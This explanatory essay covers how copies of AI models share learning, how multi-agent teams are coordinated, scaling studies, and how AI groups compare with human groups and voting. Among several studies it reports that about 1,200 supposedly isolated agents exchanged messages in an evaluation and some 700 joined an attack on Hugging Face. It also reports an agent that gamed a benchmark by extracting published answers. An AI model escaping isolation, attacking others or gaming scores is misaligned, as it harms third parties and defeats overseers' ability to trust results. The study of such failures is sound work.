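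### Merging models that trained apart

Model merging is the extreme case, in which the copies train separately and the developer combines them only once, at the end. A developer could tune one copy for tax law and another for chemistry, then average the two. Suppose the tax copy raised a certain weight by 0.2 and the chemistry copy left it alone. The weight would rise by only 0.1 in the merged model, half of the tax copy's change. Adding the changes instead of averaging them keeps both at full strength, but they can still conflict. If the chemistry copy had lowered the same weight by 0.2, the two changes would cancel out, and the merged model would lack the adjustment needed for either skill.

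*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that low-communication training has the same interference problem, and considers whether merging methods designed to reduce it could help there too. DeepSeek instead combined its specialists by distillation, a form of teaching that is much faster than human teaching.

### What copies learn after release

This pooling stops once a developer freezes a model's parameters for release. If one copy then works out how a customer's accounts are organised, this doesn't change the other copies. The averaging that Hinton describes happens during training, including reinforcement learning, where many copies practise at once and their attempts contribute to a single update.

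A released copy can still learn within a session, because all the text in the session affects what it writes next. Hinton used this at the 2023 panel to dispute the idea that brains need far fewer examples than neural networks. He argued that a blank network compares badly with an MIT undergraduate, but that the gap is much smaller for a trained language model facing a new task. This kind of learning doesn't change the weights, however, so copies have no weight changes to average when the session ends.

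The simplest way to keep what a copy learns is to save its notes in a file and add them to the text of later sessions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT already offer this kind of memory, usually for one user at a time. A company could let all its agents read the same file, and people could check and correct it. The agents would then be sharing knowledge through language, as human colleagues do with a manual. They could read the file much faster than people can, but they couldn't learn from it what nobody had managed to put into words, and every page would take up memory on the chip.

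Developers can also save records of what copies did and use them to train the next model, which may arrive months later. Genewein and colleagues count this ability to store and replay experience as an advantage of digital systems, and think it plausible that AI systems already help produce training data for their successors. They add that watching someone else make decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. For example, a record might show an agent skipping a test and delivering working software on time. A model trained on that record can't learn from it whether the test was unnecessary or the agent had good reason to expect the software to pass.

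Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, is still mainly a proposal for large language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed advocate it in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They argue that the world is far too complex for any model to capture in advance, so a model has to keep updating. They also say that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones, is "totally curable" with their algorithm. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which nobody has done.

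The cost of hardware is another obstacle. Hinton told the panel that if every case has its own rapidly changing weights, the cases can no longer share one set of weights in the computation. In the earlier example, a pair of H200 chips held one 100-gigabyte model and had room for 45 agents. If each agent had its own altered copy of the model, the pair would have room for only two agents. Storing each agent's changes as a low-rank correction of about 0.8 gigabytes would make room for 38, but a correction that small can hold only limited changes.

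A developer could instead feed every agent's experience into one shared model and keep all 45. The developer would then have to test each new version before release, and a private detail or a planted falsehood from one conversation could end up in all the copies.

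## How groups of AI agents are coordinated and what more agents add

Released copies of a model can't average their weights while they work, so several agents on one job have to coordinate mostly through text, as people do. Someone has to decide which agent does what, who receives the results and who checks them. A group can improve on a single agent by finishing the same work sooner or by producing a better result. Speed and quality need to be measured separately, because a faster group may produce a worse result.

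### How a job passes through a group

Suppose a company wants a slow program to run faster. The simplest arrangement is to have 20 agents each do the whole job on their own copy of the program. A script then runs all 20 versions, discards any that give wrong answers and keeps the fastest. Engineers call this best-of-*N* sampling. The agents never communicate, so neither mistakes nor discoveries spread between them. The method also depends on a reliable way to score the attempts.

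A lead agent, or orchestrator, works more like a manager. It reads the program, splits the work into loading the data, calculating and printing, and writes instructions for a worker on each part. The workers report back, and the lead agent combines their changes, tests the program and may send out another round of work. This needs only one line of communication per worker. But everything passes through one agent that can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the workers wait whenever it is busy.

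Agents can also message one another directly. Each suggests a way to speed up the program, reads and criticises the other suggestions, and revises its own. After a few rounds, the group votes or settles on a plan. The amount of reading grows quickly with the number of agents, because *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five agents and 4,950 for a hundred.

Agents can post results on a shared board instead of writing to each other individually. For example, one agent might post that a new sorting method cut the running time from nine seconds to six, and any other agent can start from there. A code repository lets agents share the program itself. They take the latest version, change it and put it back, and software can flag edits to the same lines. Nobody has to assign the work, though two agents may pick the same part. Developers often combine these arrangements, for example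 by running several teams that each have a board and using a script to choose the best result.

### How much time a group can save

By Amdahl's law, *N* agents that can share a fraction *F* of a job finish it at most *S* times as fast as one agent, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *F*) + *F*/*N*).

With 90 per cent of the work divisible, ten agents finish 5.3 times sooner and 1,000 agents 9.9 times sooner.

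| Divisible share of the work | 5 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The law assumes that the divisible work splits evenly and that coordination takes no time, so real groups should do worse. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies ideas from computer design to language models, treats such formulas as rough guides for agents. It describes testing their predictions as the main remaining task.

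Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, ran such a test on coding teams of one to five agents. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a mathematics library, analysed simulated data or drew an image in code, and each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks. The researchers varied how many of these tasks depended on one another. They treated the most divisible version, with 18 independent tasks, as *F* = 0.9 and the least divisible, with 16 interdependent tasks, as *F* = 0.2. They ran every combination five times.

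When tasks were assigned in advance, teams helped more on more divisible jobs, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on the most divisible jobs was 2.19 times, significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was not significantly below the limit, though a small gap would be hard to detect with so few runs.

The researchers then let the agents choose their own tasks. Across all jobs, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 times to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently erased each other's work. They also rewrote files that another agent had finished, and started tasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organised teams coped better with slow agents, because faster ones could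 pick up waiting tasks. The slowest agent typically finished 1.4 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.6 seconds when the tasks were fixed.

Teams also used more tokens to finish faster. On the least divisible jobs, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. An operator with limited chips would get far more done by giving each agent a separate job.

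*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the loss to two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids: workers have to rediscover things the planner already knew, and their outputs have to be reconciled afterwards. Splitting a task saves time only if the longest part plus this extra work takes less time than doing all the parts in sequence.

Suppose four agents each write a chapter of a manual, and the chapters take 4,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. One agent working alone would write all 12,000 tokens in sequence. The four agents write at the same time, so the group needs only as long as the longest chapter, 4,000 tokens, plus perhaps 1,500 for catching up and 2,000 for making the terminology consistent, or 7,500 in total. If the chapters were a quarter as long but catching up and fixing the terminology took as many tokens as before, one agent would need 3,000 tokens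 and the group 4,500, so the group would be slower.

The example counts tokens instead of minutes because language models are poor at predicting how long they will take. Lin, Ye and colleagues found that the models tend to give the time a human engineer would need, but estimate the length of their own output much better. Their system estimates this length before it splits a job. It then gives every worker a copy of the planner's conversation and a set of conventions for names and formats. They report that the system finished nine tasks 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

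### More agents on a fixed budget

Whether a group also gets more answers right depends heavily on whether the extra agents come with extra computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same token budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. They kept tools and instructions the same and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which covered web research, financial analysis, planning, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. With five arrangements of agents, and one older model missing from two benchmarks, they tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

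| Arrangement | Rounds of reasoning | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Lead agent and workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Lead agent, with workers also messaging each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The overhead column gives the extra rounds of reasoning compared with a single agent. Debating teams needed 3.6 times as many rounds to raise average success by about one percentage point.

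The averages combine very different results for different jobs. In financial analysis, a lead agent with workers succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent. One worker could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, the same arrangement cut the success rate from 57 to 28 per cent. One task was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent did this in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the task. It assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

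Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the growth in reasoning rounds:

rounds = 2.72 × (*N* + 0.5)^1.724.

Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly triples the number of rounds. The formula predicts about 157 rounds for ten agents, so a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves 31 tokens per round, or about 23 words, compared with about 670 tokens for a single agent. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens to reason. The number depends on the model. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

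They also found that teams tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a benchmark, because there was less left to gain while the overhead stayed the same. In software repair, where single agents averaged 52 per cent, every kind of team did worse. If this pattern held generally, better models would make teams less useful on today's tasks. But the threshold is uncertain because it is based on only six benchmarks, and the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for the small sample. Their method was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back to test it.

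### More agents with more computing

Each agent can come with its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Meta that enters machine-learning competitions with up to eight agents, each with its own H200 chip. A central program stores every solution and its score. When an agent is free, the program usually gives it a good earlier solution to improve, and sometimes two to combine. The agent runs experiments and returns a new version, which the program scores and stores. Agents don't have to wait for one another to finish before starting a new task.

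The researchers tested the system on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. They measured its percentile rank, roughly the percentage of competitors it would have beaten. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, one agent reached 56.8 in 24 hours and eight reached 71.8. They summarised the results for *N* agents working for *t* hours as

*P* = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1).

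The logarithms are to base 10, so each doubling of the agents adds less than the one before.

| Agents working for 24 hours | Percentile rank from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 100 | 82.5 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 86.6 | not tested |

The formula fits closely over the range tested, but the last two rows are extrapolations from tests of at most eight agents. The researchers also chose a formula that approaches 100 as agents are added, so we can't use it to tell whether a real group would stop improving before reaching 100. The measured scores were already levelling off, with eight agents scoring only 0.6 points higher than four after 24 hours and no higher after 72.

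A developer with a fixed number of chip-hours can use the formula to choose between more agents and more time. With 24 chip-hours, eight agents working for three hours reached 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours reached 56.8. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so a developer with twice the budget should use about 1.4 times as many agents, each working about 1.4 times as long.

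A better model also made a big difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight agents reached 81.5 in 24 hours. According to the formula, it would take about 66 agents to match that score with Gemini 3.0 Pro. That number is far outside the tested range, but the estimate suggests that upgrading the model helped as much as using several times as many agents.

The extra agents also needed access to each other's work. After 72 hours, eight agents reached 76.0 when they built on earlier solutions, but only 65.2 when they started every attempt from scratch. One agent improving its own solutions reached 63.5. Without sharing, the seven extra chips mostly produced the same result sooner.

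### A hundred agents in ten teams

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. In each case they kept only the best-scoring solution. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how it scored. The 12 tasks included speeding up GPU code, completing formal proofs, locating a source of groundwater pollution and developing a browser exploit. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for 12 hours each on all but one task.

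The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. The gap was widest on a project to formalise a proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result in mathematics, where the best team filled in 55 per cent of the missing proofs and the best lone agent filled in 19 per cent. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by between 8 and 30 per cent.

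Basic statistics explains why small teams can win. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score from several attempts is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. That multiple is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. In a task of classifying points in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

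- Best of 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- Best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. Ninety extra attempts add less than one standard deviation, too little to offset the lone agents' much lower average. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several. The calculation predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It was least accurate where many runs had failed or scores had clustered just below a ceiling.

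Large teams may also settle on an idea too soon. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team catch up quickly, but if a hundred agents all copy the same solution, they stop exploring. Ten isolated teams can follow ten different ideas. The evidence on large teams is thin, because the researchers ran each team size above ten only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a better forum might have helped the large teams.

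When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent, the teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks used for the comparison. In the pollution task, the best of ten teams with a lead agent scored 68.4, while teams with a forum averaged 76.5. The other agents had to wait for the lead agent and could learn from one another only through it. A lead agent had helped with financial analysis, where the parts were clear from the start, but nobody searching for a faster algorithm knows in advance which line of work will succeed.

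In the network task, the only one where the researchers tested longer runs, adding a second agent raised the average score more than doubling the working time did. Lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while two agents working together for six hours averaged 57.4. But the better of two agents working separately averaged 57.6, so in a team this small the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from communication.

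Using more agents could also make up for a weaker model on some tasks. Qwen teams got a better result than five agents running OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks, at the same price. GPT-5.6 Sol had a high average, but its scores varied so little that repeating the task added almost nothing.

These experiments need a lot of hardware. For one GPU-code task, running a team of 100 agents took 40 H200s and timing their code took another 100 H100s, all for 12 hours.

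### Why the two studies point in different directions

Kim and colleagues found little gain from adding agents beyond three or four, while Wang and colleagues later found gains even at a hundred. Much of the difference comes from how much computing the teams had. In Kim's study, teams of every size shared 4,800 tokens, so each agent got fewer as the team grew. In Wang's, each agent got up to 12 hours of computing, so a hundred agents had a hundred times as much as one. But extra computing can't explain all of the gain, because one team of ten also beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

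The two studies also used different generations of models. The earlier one used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older or smaller models, all released before the end of 2025, while Qwen3.8 dates from 2026. Because the tasks differed too, it is impossible to tell from these two studies how much the newer model contributed.

Stronger models don't necessarily gain more from teamwork. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams did better than lone agents on three tasks and tied on three, though on one of the tasks they won, their lead shrank from 11 per cent with 10 agents to 2 per cent with 100. Lone agents did slightly better on the Carleson proof, and on the browser task until both methods reached the maximum score. Teams gained least where the model already did well alone, which fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

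Another difference is that Wang and colleagues chose tasks with an automatic score. A poor attempt uses computing power but can't spoil the result, because a program discards it. In the earlier study, software joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their 37 per cent success rate is not evidence against making many attempts and keeping the best.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without a score, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. Their results are a good guide to work such as speeding up code, where a computer can check the answer and time it. For a business plan or a diplomatic letter, a hundred teams might produce one excellent draft that nobody recognizes as the best.

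### Thousands of agents at once

Companies already run agents on a far larger scale than these experiments. To port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, using about 50 workflows. Porting, or rewriting a program for another language or system, suits a group of agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, existing tests can check much of the result, and agents can convert many files at the same time.

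Anthropic has had roughly 30,000 agents running at the same time. Hardware and software can therefore support that many, but the agents may not have worked as a group. If their jobs were unrelated, they needed no more coordination than separate chatbot sessions do.

In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

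Cases like these show that large numbers of agents can run at once, exchange a lot of text and finish a very large job quickly, but they don't measure how much the extra agents helped. Finding out for the Bun port would require repeating the work from the same starting point with one workflow and with five, then comparing the time, tokens, remaining bugs and hours of human supervision. If planning and final checks took two of the 11 days, for example, adding workflows to the rest of the work could not have brought the port below two days.

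The number of messages agents send is an even weaker measure of gain. In the coding experiments, self-organised teams were slower than teams with assigned tasks, even though they sent many more messages, some of which were encouragement to other agents.

### How groups go wrong

Many failures start with the assignment. A lead agent may have read the whole program and discussed it at length with the customer, but the worker gets only a few lines of instructions. A worker told to make the loading code faster might remove a slow check for damaged files without knowing that the customer had insisted on it. Kim and colleagues put misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents with different versions of the facts in one category of failure. The rate of such failures was 1.8 per cent in teams with a lead agent, 3.2 per cent in debating teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, where workers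 heard from both the lead agent and one another.

Even with clear instructions, two agents can overwrite each other's work if both treat the same file as their own. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw this happen, and fixed assignments prevented it. But fixed assignments work only if someone knows all the parts of the task and their order beforehand, and in this case the researchers supplied that information. In ordinary software work, agents often discover halfway through that one part depends on another.

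Agents also lose context, meaning facts and decisions established earlier. Even a single agent can do this, because a long job may not fit in the text it can process. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the rate of such omissions was 16 to 25 per cent for single agents and 24 per cent for groups of agents working independently. It fell to 8 per cent when a lead agent gathered the findings. A group can therefore retain more context than a single agent if one member is responsible for combining the information.

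Giving every worker the full conversation would also reduce omissions, but longer texts leave room for fewer agents on the same chips.

Unchecked results can do the most damage because other agents build on them. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures multiplied wasted computation 17.2 times among independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a lead agent. The share of failed tasks rose far less, from 53 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for groups of independent agents.

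The Meta system shows how much checking can matter over a long job. When agents scored their own work, their percentile rank after 24 hours was 56.8 instead of 71.8, and two more days brought no improvement. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code gave a worthless solution a perfect score, and the search kept building on it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prevented this by hiding the answers from the agents and scoring every solution in a separate, identical environment. They also used different data to choose the final solution.

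Outside checks have to cover the method as well as the score. On another set of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11. The researchers then read the code by hand and found problems with five of the 11. On a set of questions about company finances, an agent had scored 100 per cent by downloading the original dataset, extracting the published answers and building a table that matched them to the test questions.

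A second agent could have reviewed the code, although one running on the same model may miss the same problems. The trick would have spread quickly on a forum, where agents copied whatever scored best. The automatic scorer could not detect the trick because every answer in the table was correct.

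## How AI groups compare with human groups

People also overwrite each other's files, misread instructions and copy a colleague's mistake. The failures of AI groups therefore weaken the argument only where human groups do better. A fair comparison must specify who the people are, how many there are, how long they have and what tools they may use.

### The standard AI has to beat

Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. The system also has to finish in about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. It has to do this on virtually all tasks, so AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't qualify.

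The DeepMind report uses as its standard the best result that a large, hypothetical group of experts drawn from the whole human population could achieve in principle, whether that result comes from the best individual or from a team of ideal size. No real research field is that well organised, because real fields duplicate work and compete for grants. An AI system could therefore outperform every existing institution and still not meet the standard.

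The comparison limits people to 2010 technology because AI is now one of the tools that help them do more. Chemists with a 2026 chatbot can do more than the same chemists could in 2010, and each new model improves both the AI groups and the human groups. Without a cut-off date, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology.

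Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date, under which a system would be superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved its results. They chose the definition with a date, partly because the undated one could lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that people would no longer be needed. Someone still has to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

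The 2010 standard measures whether machines have overtaken the organisations people had before modern AI. The other definition concerns whether people and AI together still beat AI alone, which somebody needs to know before deciding whether a hospital or laboratory can do without its staff. A system could pass the 2010 standard and still do better with people for many years.

Researchers can't run the 2010 test directly. If they gave an AI a problem that some field solved between 2010 and 2020, the solution would probably be in its training data. They can instead look at what makes human groups capable and check whether groups of AI copies have it too.

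### What human groups have

Groups get much of their ability from dividing labour. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had owned every earlier physics text. He also relied on those texts. Each generation starts with the tools and books of the last, so a student can learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to find.

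AI models share in this accumulated culture because they train on it, and each copy has read more than any person could. They specialise less well. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because it tends to consist of instructing a general model to play a role. A human chemist and a human lawyer have spent years learning different things, but two copies of a model told to play those roles still have the same knowledge. Most of the gain in AI groups therefore comes from working in parallel.

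Psychologists have also asked whether a group has a general level of ability, as a person seems to. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in their scores. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in 699 people working in groups of two to five.

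In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor, which the researchers call *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. A group's result at checkers correlated at 0.52 with its *c* and at 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, and the second correlation could easily be chance with 40 groups. A second study, with 152 groups and an architectural design task, had similar results. Groups did better when members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

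Later evidence is weaker. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on such final tasks. This is half the original figure, so *c* explains about 7 per cent of the differences in performance instead of 27. A larger analysis by Riedl and colleagues, covering 1,356 groups, again found one factor, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it left out studies by other researchers, most of which contradict its finding. In their own tests of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. They also review work by Bates and Gupta, who concluded that members' average IQ accounts for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

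If Bates and Gupta are right, improving a model almost automatically improves a group of its copies, but if Woolley and colleagues are right, a group of excellent copies may still perform poorly. The experiments with AI agents offer some support for both views. A better model helped about as much as adding many agents, but the same agents also did much better or worse depending on how they were arranged. The human groups in Woolley's experiments had at most five members, so these results are weak evidence about a research field of 20,000.

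### Why a majority can be wiser than its members

A large group can also correct its members' mistakes. Suppose three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they vote. All three are right with a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any member. For an odd number of voters *N*, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

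*P* = the sum, over every *k* greater than *N*/2, of C(*N*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* − *k*</sup>,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *N*. With 11 voters at 60 per cent, *P* is 75 per cent. With 101 voters it is about 98 per cent.

According to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right under certain conditions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists them: voters choose one of two options, they are equally able, each is right more often than not, and they vote independently. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

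Independence is the hardest condition for copies to meet. If 101 people have all read the same mistaken article, their votes are worth little more than one. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two members. It is 0 if one member's mistake gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The average of *N* independent votes has a variance of *s*²/*N*, where *s*² is the variance of a single vote. When every pair has correlation *r*, the variance rises to *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is

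*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

| Error correlation | Worth of 5 members | Worth of 100 | Worth of 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

1,000 AI copies with an error correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent voters, and a million copies are hardly any better. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand does about as well as ten independent members.

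The formula compares how much the vote varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. In a made-up test, a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 60 easy questions right, but only a 10 per cent chance on each of 40 misleading ones. One copy scores 58 on average. If 1,000 copies vote, they get practically all of the easy questions right and practically all of the misleading ones wrong, so they score about 60, two points more than a single copy. The error correlation in this example is 0.63.

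### How often language models make the same mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this effect in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. They ran 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five tests of mathematics and knowledge. The error correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. Enlarging a team from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

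These models are small, and 11 of the 13 gave an answer before writing out any reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation, 0.66 on average, and voting among 30 copies beat a single copy by 7.2 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Nearly all current leading models reason first, so they may gain more from voting than the 13 models did on average.

Averaging numerical guesses worked no better. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the median guess at the weight of an ox at a country fair was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight. Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave their models rough estimation problems and counted an answer as correct if it was within a factor of ten. A single copy was correct 31.6 per cent of the time, and the average of 30 copies was correct 33.4 per cent of the time.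 About 87 per cent of the squared error came from a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question. Some of the reference answers were implausible, but the pattern was the same without those questions.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend has continued, today's best models may be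 worse at correcting one another than earlier ones were, though they also make fewer errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, while an unlimited human crowd would be equivalent to between 3.3 and 10.

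The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 per cent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently, so weak forecasts alone can raise the correlation. The human range also comes from other research that used different questions. But the human crowd was clearly more accurate. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161.

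Shared errors can make a group's majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but most of the others often agreed on the same attractive wrong answer.

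Sameness is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with identical responses scoring 1. In 79 per cent of cases, the responses from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

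Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier researchers compared these scores with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. Two responses to the same request can express different ideas and still score highly, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither team collected answers from people, and a thousand people might well have produced plenty of river metaphors too, since rivers are an old metaphor for time.

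### Ways to make copies less alike

Operators can give a thousand copies of a model different text to work from. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of one model classified speakers at council meetings, each using different inputs. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each version's errors were unique to that version, and the majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single version. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

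Making the model pick its words more randomly is a poorer remedy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with one model, the copies disagreed more, but mostly because they gave a wider range of wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

Tools can give copies of a model information that isn't in their shared parameters. An agent that runs a program finds out whether it crashes, even if every copy expected it to work. Ten agents that each read a different archive bring back different facts. The benefit shrinks if they all use the same search engine and read the same top result, as people often do.

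Fine-tuning can create larger differences if the training data differ. According to *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025), models with the same architecture and fine-tuning data often end up with similar solutions. If some copies train on tax law and others on chemistry, they should make less similar mistakes, but fewer of them will be competent to vote on a tax question.

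A team of different models can still do worse than its strongest member. Fortuna and Bertalanič picked the best combination of five models they could find, which reduced the correlation between the models' errors to 0.37. The team's vote was right 83.2 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more than its average member, but its strongest member was right 86.8 per cent of the time. On the estimation problems, where no member was far ahead, a mixed team of five small models beat all its members. An operator with one outstanding model and four mediocre ones should usually ask the outstanding one alone, or at least give its vote more weight.

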